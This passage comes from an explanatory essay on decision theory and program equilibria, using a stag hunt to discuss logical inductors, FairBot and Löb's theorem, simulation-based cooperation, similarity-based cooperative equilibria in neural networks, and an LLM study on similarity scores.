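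The strong hunter could have done better by fixing a simple policy before it ran the simulation. Suppose the weak hunter can follow the first 1,000 steps of the strong hunter's program. If the program commits within those steps to hunting stag whatever it later computes, the weak hunter can check this and join in. Let v be the probability that the weak hunter does so, and assume that otherwise it hunts hare. The unconditional policy is then worth 4v to the strong hunter, compared with 3 for carrying on as before, so it is better when v exceeds 3/4.

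A safer policy is to keep matching but state the matching rule in a form the weak hunter can check within the first 1,000 steps. With probability m, the weak hunter understands and trusts the rule, so it hunts stag and both get 4. Otherwise it hunts hare, the strong hunter matches it, and both get 3. The strong hunter's expected payoff is therefore 3 + m, and the policy can't leave it worse off.

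| v, chance that the weak hunter joins "always stag" | m, chance that it trusts "match" | Value of "always stag" | Value of "match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The unconditional policy can be better because it is easier to verify. The weak hunter has to verify that a much larger program will simulate it correctly before it can trust the matching rule, but it only has to see that the program ignores the simulation to trust "always stag".

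In either case, the strong hunter has to commit to the policy early enough for its partner to take that commitment into account. If it simulates its partner first and finds that the partner will hunt hare, resolving to hunt stag would give it a payoff of 0.

### Two obstacles for logical inductors

A proof-based agent can't represent a partner that joins in with probability 0.7, because it acts only on payoffs that it can prove. Some researchers have therefore tried to build agents on logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them as they run. A logical inductor works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on claims such as "this program outputs stag", and the prices serve as probabilities. The design ensures that no trader with limited computing time can profit indefinitely from errors in the prices.

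The obvious agent uses the market to estimate its payoff given each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two ways this fails.

One obstacle is that the agent never observes what would have happened had it acted differently. In Garrabrant's example, the agent can take $5 or $10. A trader that starts with most of the market's wealth bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The agent believes the prices and takes the $5. Bets that depend on its taking the $10 are then void, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet in the next round. A hunter could be misled in the same way into never hunting stag, even with a partner who would always have joined in.

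The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries each action at random. It then learns that $10 is better than $5. But a predictor no more powerful than the agent can't foresee when the agent will explore, so exploring misleads the agent about how the prediction depends on its choice.

Garrabrant shows this with an agent that gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one for being predicted to take the $5. The prediction stays the same when the agent explores, so taking the $10 always looks better. The agent learns to take it almost every time and misses the large reward. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma with an equally powerful partner that tries to imitate it, the agent learns to defect because its random defections earn more.

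In the stag hunt, exploration would neither undermine a successful partnership nor rescue a failed one. If the imitator expects stag, an occasional hare earns the agent 3 instead of 4, and if the imitator expects hare, an occasional stag earns the agent 0 instead of 3. Either way, the agent keeps hunting what the imitator expects. The agent officially follows the conditional variant, yet it learns to value stag as the causal variant would, because its evidence comes from choices its partner couldn't predict.

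Garrabrant's other obstacle is closer to the strong hunter's difficulty. An agent chooses between $5 and $10 and knows a secret bit, which is 0 or 1. A predictor does not know the bit but knows exactly what the agent would do for either value. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is therefore to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1.

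The agent takes the $10 in both cases. When the bit is 1, it can't influence what it would have done had the bit been 0. When the bit is 0, it has nothing to gain from the prediction. An ordinary updateless agent would choose a whole policy using its prior from before it learned the bit. But a logical inductor doesn't form its beliefs by updating a fixed prior on evidence, so this agent has no such prior to use. The strong hunter is in the same position once it has computed its partner's move.

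### Choosing a policy after a little thought

An agent that can't return to an earlier state of belief could make the important decision while it is still in that state. Demski proposed this in 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. An agent with time to run its logical inductor for n steps first runs it for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the later beliefs as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for the full n steps and takes the action the policy returns.

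This works against the weak predictor if f(n) is small enough. The agent chooses its policy before it can compute the prediction, and the predictor has enough time to reproduce that choice. At that point, the agent still expects a policy of taking one box to lead the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise.

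A strong hunter that uses this method would commit early to a policy of hunting stag, and the weak hunter would join it. The strong hunter would have no reason to copy the trick with the 95%. The weak hunter joins if stag is more than 75% likely, but once it has joined, the strong hunter gets 1 less each time it takes a hare instead.

The method depends on a good choice of f. If the weak hunter can follow 1,000 steps and the strong hunter fixes its policy after 5,000, the weak hunter never sees the policy. If the strong hunter fixes its policy after 10 steps, its beliefs may be so poor that it chooses hare, or something worse. Demski offers no principle for choosing when to fix the policy, and his results concern only what happens eventually, over an endless series of ever larger versions of the problem. He calls the method "just a dirty trick", but says it solves more problems than any other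 trick he knows of.

It doesn't solve all of them. In Troll Bridge, the proof that crossing leads to disaster eventually becomes short enough for the early stage to find, however slowly f grows. From then on, the agent refuses to cross. The agent also can't switch to a policy that further thought shows would have been better, unless its current policy happens to allow the switch.

Demski prefers his method to asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal that also used logical inductors. That theory treats an agent as a sequence of programs facing larger and larger versions of a decision problem. He hoped his method would keep that theory's success with the weak predictor without getting game theory "horribly wrong". *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* calls the theory a possible candidate for progress but says basic questions about its performance remain unsettled.

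It is also unclear what happens when both agents choose policies early. Demski expects the result to change dramatically if they choose at different times. For the prisoner's dilemma, he suggests a plausible policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. If two NicerBots predict each other accurately, each tries to cooperate slightly more often than the other, so both end up at the maximum probability of 1. But this isn't an equilibrium, since either player could gain by cooperating slightly less often.

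In the stag hunt, two hunters that follow NicerBot both hunt stag with certainty, and neither can improve on its payoff of 4. So the policy seems better suited to hunters than to the players Demski had in mind, as long as each hunter's estimate of the other is accurate.

### Learning not to simulate

An agent that faces the weak predictor many times might learn to take one box because this leads the predictor to fill the box in later rounds. One objection is that this fails when the agent expects no more such problems, because it then has no future reward to protect and a predictor can foresee that it will take both boxes. If both sides know which round is the last, the same reasoning can undo cooperation in earlier rounds. The last round threatens cooperation less in the stag hunt, because neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who hunts stag.

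The participant who raised this objection suggested that the agent spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems. It could then discover that deciding early often leads to a better outcome, perhaps soon enough to decide early in the real problem.

A reply turned the idea of deciding early into a model in which the agent learns when to avoid computationally intensive programs. The agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a predictor that can read its program. The predictor simulates the agent successfully unless the agent runs something that takes too much computation, in which case the predictor may defect. The agent can learn the hypothesis that if it runs no such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates. No other hypothesis guarantees a better payoff, so the agent comes to cooperate.

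This agent treats running a program as an action with consequences, which the proof-based agent can't do. The model assumes that the agent's prior allows computations to have side effects, that the predictor can't be exploited, and that the agent cares enough about later rounds to spend time learning. For a strong hunter with a doubtful partner, the hypothesis would be "if I don't simulate and I hunt stag, my partner hunts stag", under which the hunter would get 4 per hunt instead of 3.

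The model also partly addresses the objection about the last round. The predictor runs a new simulation of the agent in every round, so an agent that has already learned the hypothesis still expects to gain by cooperating in the last one.

In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan and Oesterheld discuss how programs can reach a cooperative equilibrium by simulating each other, and whether such programs are compatible with programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other (Filan, 2026).

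### Whether the problem is fair

Some people think the problem is unfair, so no repair is needed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to the agent's decision, however the agent reaches it. Chris Leong argues in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* that this defence doesn't work here. The predictor can reliably predict only agents whose algorithms are simple enough, so the algorithm matters as well as the decision.

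One reply is to consider a long series of these problems, in which the predictor can study all earlier rounds. If the predictor is a logical inductor, it will eventually learn any consistent policy, whatever program produces it, so only the policy matters. This is a good answer for the long run, but it doesn't settle what happens in a single round, where the predictor can study only the agent's program.

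Another objection is that the predictor might as well be a rock with "both boxes" written on it, since its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and that the agent is therefore right to take both boxes. But the words on a rock would be the same for every agent, whereas this predictor would have filled the box for a program that always takes one box. It leaves the box empty because of something it has correctly worked out about the agent.

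Other critics wanted to exclude the problem by definition. On their view, a proper decision problem takes a strategy as input and returns an outcome, and it may not refer to the agent's program in any other way. Otherwise, they argued, we would have to accept silly problems, such as one that pays a dollar only to agents whose source code is a prime number. Defenders answered that a real agent is part of the world it acts in. That world may contain disguised copies of the agent's program, and there is no general way to find them all and separate them from everything else.

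The strong hunter's case supports Leong on the narrow point. Two strong hunters may both be certain to hunt stag if their partner does, yet one gets 4 and the other 3 because the weak hunter can verify only one of their programs. This is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, but any partner with limited computing power has to behave this way, since it can rely only on what it can check. An agent that performs well only in fair problems would still get the hare rather than the stag.

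## Different programs that prove facts about each other

If two hunters can check each other's programs, they may not need to have anything else in common.

In the 2010 discussion of the numbered copies, a commenter suggested to Wei Dai that even if two players run different programs, the first can still reason about the second, who is reasoning about the first. Dai replied that there were now two proposed sources of logical correlation, mutual prediction and shared source code. He did not see how mutual prediction could work at all, and asked for a problem it would solve.

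If A has to simulate B to predict it, and B has to simulate A, the result is a regress in which neither simulation finishes.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Each program can avoid this problem by looking for a proof about its partner instead of running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that reads its partner's source code. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In the stag hunt, FairBot hunts stag if PA proves that its partner will, and otherwise hunts hare. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never hunts stag alone, so its payoff is always at least 3.

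FairBot's rule suits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, the game it was designed for. In a prisoner's dilemma, a FairBot that cooperates after proving its partner will cooperate gives up the gain from defecting. In a stag hunt, a hunter that has proved its partner will hunt stag can do no better than to hunt stag too.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev was the first to show. This result is not obvious, since each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. None gave a correct argument at first, and most expected both searches to end without a proof.

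Like the Troll Bridge argument, the proof uses Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if PA can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X", it can prove X. Let *a* be the statement "A hunts stag" and *b* the statement "B hunts stag".

1. By A's rule, if PA proves *b*, then *a* is true.
2. By B's rule, if PA proves *a*, then *b* is true.
3. Any proof of "*a* and *b*" also provides a proof of *a* and a proof of *b*.
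4. So if PA proves "*a* and *b*", then "*a* and *b*" is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the two programs' rules and elementary logic, so PA can prove the statement in step 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "*a* and *b*".
7. Each hunter finds a proof that the other will hunt stag, so both hunt stag and get 4.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, sketch the reasoning behind step 6. It starts from a sentence L, "If PA proves this sentence, both hunters hunt stag." Suppose PA proves L. PA can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. From these, it proves that both hunters hunt stag, and by step 4 they do. So if PA proves L, both hunters hunt stag. This is L itself, so we have proved L, and PA can prove it by the same argument. Therefore both hunters hunt stag.

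The derivation doesn't require A and B to share any code. One could be written in Python and the other in C++, by programmers who have never met. By contrast, an older program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself stops cooperating if someone adds a comment to one of the copies. Mutual proof does require each program to read the other's true source code, however, which is why *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept.

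### Why the hunters settle on stag

Both hunting hare also looks consistent with FairBot's rule, since neither would then find a proof. Barasz and colleagues attribute the stag outcome to the fact that FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Critch and colleagues reverse this with a program that cooperates by default and defects only if it proves that its partner will defect. The derivation above still works with "hare" in place of "stag", so two such hunters with long enough searches both hunt hare.

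Demski explains why by treating these programs as strategies in an imaginary repeated game, where a statement counts as proved in a given round if it was true in every earlier round. FairBot becomes the strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and never cooperates again. The first round has no history, so every statement counts as proved. FairBot starts with stag because it has "proved" that its partner hunts stag, and the trusting program starts with hare because it has "proved" the opposite. The real programs do whatever the rounds settle on.

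| Rules of the two hunters | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are FairBots | Stag, stag | Stag, stag | Stag, stag |
| Both are trusting | Hare, hare | Hare, hare | Hare, hare |
| FairBot and a trusting hunter | Stag, hare | Hare, stag | Hare, stag |
| Two meeting places, listed in the same order | Ford, ford | Ford, ford | Ford, ford |
| Two meeting places, listed in opposite orders | Ford, oak | Oak, ford | Hare, hare |

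The trusting hunter does worst in the third row, where it hunts stag alone and gets 0. Critch and colleagues conjectured this outcome for programs with limited searches but couldn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a specific proof system, and Lean has checked the proof. In terms of hunters, the paper's argument is that swapping the words "stag" and "hare" turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof about the opposite act. The two programs must therefore act differently, and since FairBot never hunts stag alone, the trusting hunter does.

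The last two rows return to the hunters who had to choose between the ford and the oak. Each program now looks for a proof that its partner will go to the first place on its list, then for a proof about the second place, and hunts hare if it finds neither. The hunters meet if their lists are in the same order, and both hunt hare if the orders are opposite. So programs that can prove facts about each other don't need shared code to meet, but they still need a shared ordering. Each hunter now loses only 1 from a mismatch, because neither waits alone. Barasz and colleagues list games with several good outcomes among their open problems.

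Dai's problem, in which the copies must choose different letters, causes the same trouble. Suppose each program chooses A if it proves that the other chooses B, B if it proves that the other chooses A, and A if it finds neither proof. The rounds settle on A for both programs, so they get nothing. FairBot shows that mutual prediction can work, but it doesn't solve Dai's problem.

Demski concludes that the best available model of how updateless agents might come to cooperate is effectively a repeated-game strategy. This is part of what he means by saying that such handshakes turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If players choose between submitting FairBot and a program that always defects, the new game is even easier than a stag hunt. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, two FairBots get 2 each and every other pairing gives 1 each, so submitting FairBot carries no risk. Reading source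 code therefore makes mutual cooperation possible, but the worse outcome, in which both players submit "always defect", is still an equilibrium, just as both hunters choosing hare is in a stag hunt.

### Differences that still break the link

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If a FairBot only checks proofs of up to k characters and k is too small, it defects even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof that the program cooperates is too long. When k is above some threshold, two FairBots cooperate. Different programs with different limits also cooperate if both limits are high enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. If one hunter's limit is too low, it hunts hare. The other hunter then finds no proof that its partner hunts stag,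 so it hunts hare too, and both get 3.

Searching through all strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order makes no difference to the theorem, so a program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. This doesn't help when a partner's code is too complicated for anyone to prove much about it. FairBot will then hunt hare even if the partner always hunts stag, leaving the partner with a payoff of 0.

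Differences in the strength of the hunters' theories need not prevent cooperation. According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots can cooperate even if one's theory assumes that PA is consistent and the other's assumes that it isn't, as long as both theories include a common system in which the derivation works. Cooperation can fail when an agent's rule requires more than a proof of cooperation. In Demski's rounds, the WaitFairBot of Barasz and colleagues defects for a number of rounds before it will consider cooperating. After the first defection, FairBot never cooperates again, so both get 3 in the stag hunt.

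PrudentBot, from the same paper, cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its partner cooperates with it and a proof in PA+1 that the partner defects against a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The second proof needs this axiom when the partner is FairBot, because FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only if it fails to find a proof that the defector cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and FairBot would find such a proof. PA can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency.

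PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against a program that always cooperates. That defection raises its payoff in a prisoner's dilemma but lowers it in a stag hunt, where PrudentBot gets 3 for hunting hare instead of 4 for hunting stag, and the other program gets 0.

Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with limited searches exists. Duclaux and colleagues explain that this is hard because proving that a search fails may take a longer proof than any the search examined. For example, a program might search for a proof, up to some length, that it will hunt hare, then hunt stag if it finds one and hare otherwise. Any such proof would have a false conclusion, so the search fails and the program hunts hare. A proof of that fact must therefore be longer than the limit, or the search would have found it.

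FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate, may fail to cooperate even with a generous partner. One such partner cooperates unless it finds a proof that it is facing a particular named program. It cooperates with FairBot only because its search for that proof fails. Whether a FairBot with the same search limit can prove that this partner will cooperate depends on an open question about how long proofs of consistency have to be. If it can't, the partner hunts stag alone while FairBot hunts hare.

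The handshake fails for hunters that estimate probabilities instead of looking for proofs, as *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* points out about logical inductors and reflective oracles. If each hunts stag only when it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to, then expecting the partner to hunt stag and expecting it to hunt hare are both self-confirming again. Randomness alone doesn't prevent the handshake, since Critch and colleagues show that it works for programs that, for example, cooperate with probability 0.9 when they prove that their partner will cooperate with at least that probability. If a hunter's partner is such a program, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 3.6.

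### Simulating instead of proving

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) uses randomness to stop the regress. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its partner's program playing against it and copies the partner's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating. With ε = 0.05, this takes 20 runs on average. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that move, so both hunters always hunt stag.

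Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. His program loses a little by starting generously. With a partner that always hunts hare, the program hunts stag alone 5% of the time and averages 2.85.

| Hunter's program | Partner always hunts stag | Partner always hunts hare | Partner is FairBot |
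|---|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Stag only with an exact copy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| FairBot | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Simulator, ε = 0.05 | 4 | 2.85 | 4 |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulator and FairBot cooperate, although they work by very different methods. A proof that the simulator cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the simulator would then cooperate too, so Löb's theorem applies again. PrudentBot needs an adjustment, because the simulator sometimes cooperates even with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot can require a proof that its partner defects against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ, and the pair cooperates if θ is no more than 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, they cooperate at θ = 0.95, but at θ = 0.99 PrudentBot hunts hare for a payoff of 3 and the simulator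 averages 2.85.

Simulation also works on partners whose behaviour is hard to prove anything about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but one can still run the network.

With more than two players, the simulations may never end. If a hunt needs three hunters and each simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.9 when ε = 0.05. Cooper and colleagues have the programs use a shared random sequence to decide how deep the simulations go, and each program simulates the others only at shallower levels. They prove that such programs can support, in equilibrium, any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to. In the two-player stag hunt, hare guarantees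 3, so these payoffs include 4 each. They also include less efficient outcomes that pay each hunter only slightly more than 3, so the programmers still have to settle on one outcome. Cooper and colleagues also show that no programs of this kind can support the full range of payoffs without shared randomness.

### Is this subjunctive dependence?

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence in terms of a function that two systems both compute. Two FairBots by different authors need not share such a function. Their acts also don't cause each other, which Critch illustrates by imagining the programs running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Yet it is logically impossible for FairBot to cooperate while its partner defects.

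Each program is in effect the other's predictor, which creates a loop that the causal variant's graphs don't allow. The dependence is also asymmetric. If A's function returned hare, B could not prove that A hunts stag, so B would hunt hare too. If A's function returned stag, B would hunt stag only if it could prove that A does. Setting A's output to stag therefore doesn't determine what B does, and q depends partly on how easy A is to understand.

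A program from Critch and colleagues comes closer to the reasoning updateless theory recommends. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its partner's. In the stag hunt, this amounts to proving that hunting stag yields 4, which is the first proof Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based agent would search for. Two of these programs cooperate with each other, and each cooperates with FairBot.

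The "implies" here is ordinary logical implication, which is true whenever its first part is false. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, show how this can mislead an agent. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, PA also proves that the action would lead to the best possible outcome. The program avoids this problem because a proof that it won't hunt stag would also prove the implication, which would make it hunt stag. So if PA is sound, no such proof exists. These hunters can therefore both hunt stag without a theory of counterpossibles.

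Authors who can still choose which program to submit don't seem to need logical dependence to justify submitting FairBot. FairBot never weighs stag against hare, because its author did that when writing it. The partner reads the finished code, so the author's choice of code causes the partner to hunt stag, and a causal decision theorist would have good reason to submit FairBot too. This causal argument doesn't cover an agent that is already running and has to decide what to expect from its partner. It also doesn't cover the alien algorithm that matches the agent 90% of the time, since the alien has never read the agent's code.

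## Neural networks that are told how much they differ

FairBot has to read its partner's whole program. A less demanding arrangement would tell each hunter only how similar the two programs are, but it requires a way to measure similarity. In an online discussion of cooperation between similar agents, one participant asked for a smooth measure, so that two algorithms that differ only in some extremely unlikely case lose almost no cooperation. The participant didn't think anyone knew how to build one.

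The participant also argued that counting how often two agents choose alike isn't enough. An agent that always cooperates makes the same choice every time as a program that can only cooperate, but it would do better to defect against that program.

Johannes Treutlein replied by imagining an oracle that knows which pairs of outputs two algorithms could jointly produce. For an agent unsure about its partner's algorithm, or about the oracle's answer, the correlation would change smoothly with its beliefs. Two fully specified algorithms would still be either logically identical or not. Treutlein didn't know what the oracle would do in general, and could imagine it implying that humans never correlate with anything.

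### Submitting a policy

Near-copies are common in software. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that different people may use slightly different copies of one agent, and that philosophical decision theory gives little guidance on building agents that cooperate with such copies. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) approach this problem in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, posted in November 2022 and presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS the following year. They take a measure of the difference between agents as given and ask what the agents could achieve with it.

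Two designers each submit a policy π, a function from a number to a possibly random action. A function called diff takes both policies and returns two numbers, d₁ and d₂, which may include noise. Each policy sees only its own number and then acts in an ordinary game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Designer i's payoff is

V_i(π₁, π₂) = E[ u_i( π₁(d₁), π₂(d₂) ) ], where (d₁, d₂) = diff(π₁, π₂)

The simplest useful policy cooperates if the reported difference is at most a threshold θ and otherwise defects. If the designers can submit only such policies, the gap between the two thresholds is a natural measure of difference. The difference reported to policy i is then d_i = |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z_i, where Z₁ and Z₂ are separate random errors.

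Suppose each error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each policy receives 1/4 plus its error, so the first cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate.

A designer might want to lower its policy's threshold from 1 to 1 − δ so that the policy defects more often. The policy then receives a difference of δ plus the error, and cooperates only if the error is at most 1 − 2δ. The partner still has a threshold of 1, so it cooperates if its error is at most 1 − δ. The policy's probability of defecting therefore rises by 2δ, and the partner's by δ. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and G from the partner's cooperation, so the designer gains 2δ and loses Gδ. The change doesn't benefit the designer if G is at least 2, and G is 2 in Soares and Fallenstein's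 version.

Like the argument about the author who submits FairBot, this one does not require logical dependence, because a designer's choice of policy causes the partner to see a different number. Oesterheld and colleagues chose the designers' perspective partly to avoid the philosophical dispute over what the agent itself should do.

The noise also makes cooperation change smoothly, much as Treutlein had suggested uncertainty might, so a small gap between thresholds reduces cooperation only slightly. More noise isn't necessarily an obstacle, since if the errors become ten times larger, the designers can make their thresholds ten times larger too. The shape of the noise matters more. When G is 2 and the errors follow a single-peaked distribution that gives every interval positive probability, such as the bell curve, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of equal thresholds at or below the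 peak. With a bell curve, both players can therefore cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

### What the theorems guarantee

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games. A pair of strategies in the original game can be the outcome of an equilibrium, under some diff function, if and only if it gives each player at least the payoff that player can guarantee itself. In the stag hunt that payoff is 3, so the possible outcomes are those in which each hunter hunts stag at least 3/4 of the time, and the one in which neither ever does.

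The proof chooses a diff function that produces the desired outcome. Each policy plays its part in that outcome if it sees 0 and punishes the other player if it sees 1, and diff returns 0 only for the intended pair of policies. Diff is therefore a test for an exact match rather than a smooth measure, so the theorem shows that one bit of information can be enough, but not much about what a natural measure would achieve. Every equilibrium of the original game also remains an equilibrium, because both designers can submit policies that ignore the number. For example, two hunters that always hunt hare are in equilibrium under any measure.

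A second theorem limits the outcomes. Under its conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other gives both players the same payoff. The diff function must meet three conditions:

- It treats the two players alike.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does.
- A policy can play almost any strategy while looking as different from its partner as possible, so a high number reveals little.

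The game must also be symmetric and additively decomposable, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on its partner's. The prisoner's dilemma has this form, but the stag hunt doesn't, because a partner's switch from hare to stag is worth 4 to a stag hunter and nothing to a hare hunter. The theorem doesn't apply to the stag hunt, but this matters little because both hunters already agree that hunting stag together is best.

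### Training the networks

To test whether neural networks could learn such policies, Oesterheld and colleagues built a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated task. An action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. Two fixed functions, built from sine waves, represent full cooperation and full defection. The game penalizes a network for how far its own outputs are from defection, and five times as heavily for how far its partner's outputs are from cooperation. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5.

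Each network had 8,964 parameters, very small even for 2022, and took the reported difference between the two networks as an eleventh input. This difference was the average distance between their outputs at 50 test points, plus noise. Each test point combined ten ordinary inputs with a hypothetical reported difference, so the measure also covered how the networks would respond to different reports.

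In the main training method, the networks took turns improving their own payoffs, each against the current version of the other. When the networks started out random, essentially all 26 runs ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Conditional cooperation is a good reply only to a partner that already cooperates conditionally, which a random network almost never does.

The researchers therefore added a pretraining step. Each network first learned to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught it to cooperate at low scores and move towards defection as the score rose. After the same turn-taking, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by only 0.04. In all but one of these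 26 runs, none of 10,000 small random changes to either network improved its payoff, which suggests that the networks had reached at least local equilibria.

The networks cooperated almost completely after pretraining, but they quickly unlearned part of this once they trained against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that random opponents are a poor substitute for trained ones, so a network may learn to cooperate with partners that are too different. Another method they tried, in which each network's training accounts for how its partner will learn, sometimes produced cooperation without pretraining. However, the same settings could succeed or fail depending on the random starting point.

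The networks were not trained on the stag hunt. The pretraining should carry over to it, since stag is the better choice with a copy and hare is better with a random partner that hunts stag less than 3/4 of the time. The later unlearning should be a smaller problem, because a hunter gains nothing by switching to hare when its partner reliably hunts stag.

### One shared score or two private ones

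The same analysis applies to hunters. Suppose each hunts stag if the reported difference is at most its threshold t, and that difference is again the gap between their thresholds plus an error between 0 and 1.

Two hunters that see the same number and share a threshold t always make the same choice. They hunt stag together with probability t, so each averages 4t + 3(1 − t) = 3 + t. A hunter that lowers its threshold by a small δ loses 2δ, because there are fewer joint hunts. One that raises it by δ loses 4δ, because its partner now sees a larger difference and sometimes leaves it to hunt stag alone. Every shared threshold from 0 to 1 is therefore stable. The hunters would do best with t = 1, but they could get stuck at a lower threshold, such as 0.2.

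With separate errors, a hunter also has to consider whether its partner's score fell below the partner's threshold. If the thresholds are equal, each hunter independently hunts stag with probability t, so q = t and the average payoff is 4t² + 3(1 − t). The best alternative is never to hunt stag, which gives a payoff of 3, so the threshold is stable only if t is at least 3/4.

| Threshold of both hunters | Average payoff, shared score | Average payoff, private scores |
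|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 (not stable) |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

With private scores, the best act can also differ from the one the best policy prescribes. Suppose both thresholds are 0.9 and one hunter sees 0.95. Its policy prescribes hunting hare, for a payoff of 3. But its partner's error is independent, so the partner still hunts stag with probability 0.9, which gives hunting stag an expected payoff of 3.6. The hunter would do better to break its policy at this point, but if it had submitted a policy of always hunting stag, it would have looked very different from its partner, and the partner would have hunted hare.

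In these examples the hunters know each other's thresholds, so they learn nothing new about each other from the score. Strangers have to infer how much they differ from the score. Suppose the score may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, both hunters use a threshold of 0.5, and neither has any prior idea how different they are. If they share a single score of 0.5, both hunt stag. If each sees a separate, private score, a hunter that sees 0.5 thinks its partner's score is equally likely to be above or below 0.5, so hunting stag has an expected payoff of only 2. It should hunt stag only at scores below about 0.44, where the chance that its partner's score is under 0.5 reaches 3/4. If its partner also moves to 0.44, the hunter should move to 0.38, and so on until neither hunts stag at any score.

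In a well-known 1993 result of this kind, the game theorists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that when players receive slightly noisy private information about the payoffs, the noise can lead them to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which here is hunting hare. Their result concerns uncertainty about payoffs, not similarity, and it requires that some possible payoffs make one act best whatever the partner does. No difference score does that in the stag hunt, so it is still an equilibrium for both hunters to ignore their scores and always hunt stag. The hunters can also avoid the collapse if they have strong prior evidence that they are alike, because each will then attribute a high difference score to error and expect its partner to have seen a lower one.

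### Language models that receive a score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested how language models use similarity scores. They told nine models, mostly inexpensive ones, that the other player's decision-making was a given percentage similar to their own and that the other player saw the same figure. Unlike the designers in the earlier paper, these models had to decide what to do after reading the score, so they faced the question of whether to treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's.

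In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Their full cooperation began between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that defection is dominant. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%, where its recorded reasoning was that both players would recognise defection as dominant and choose it.

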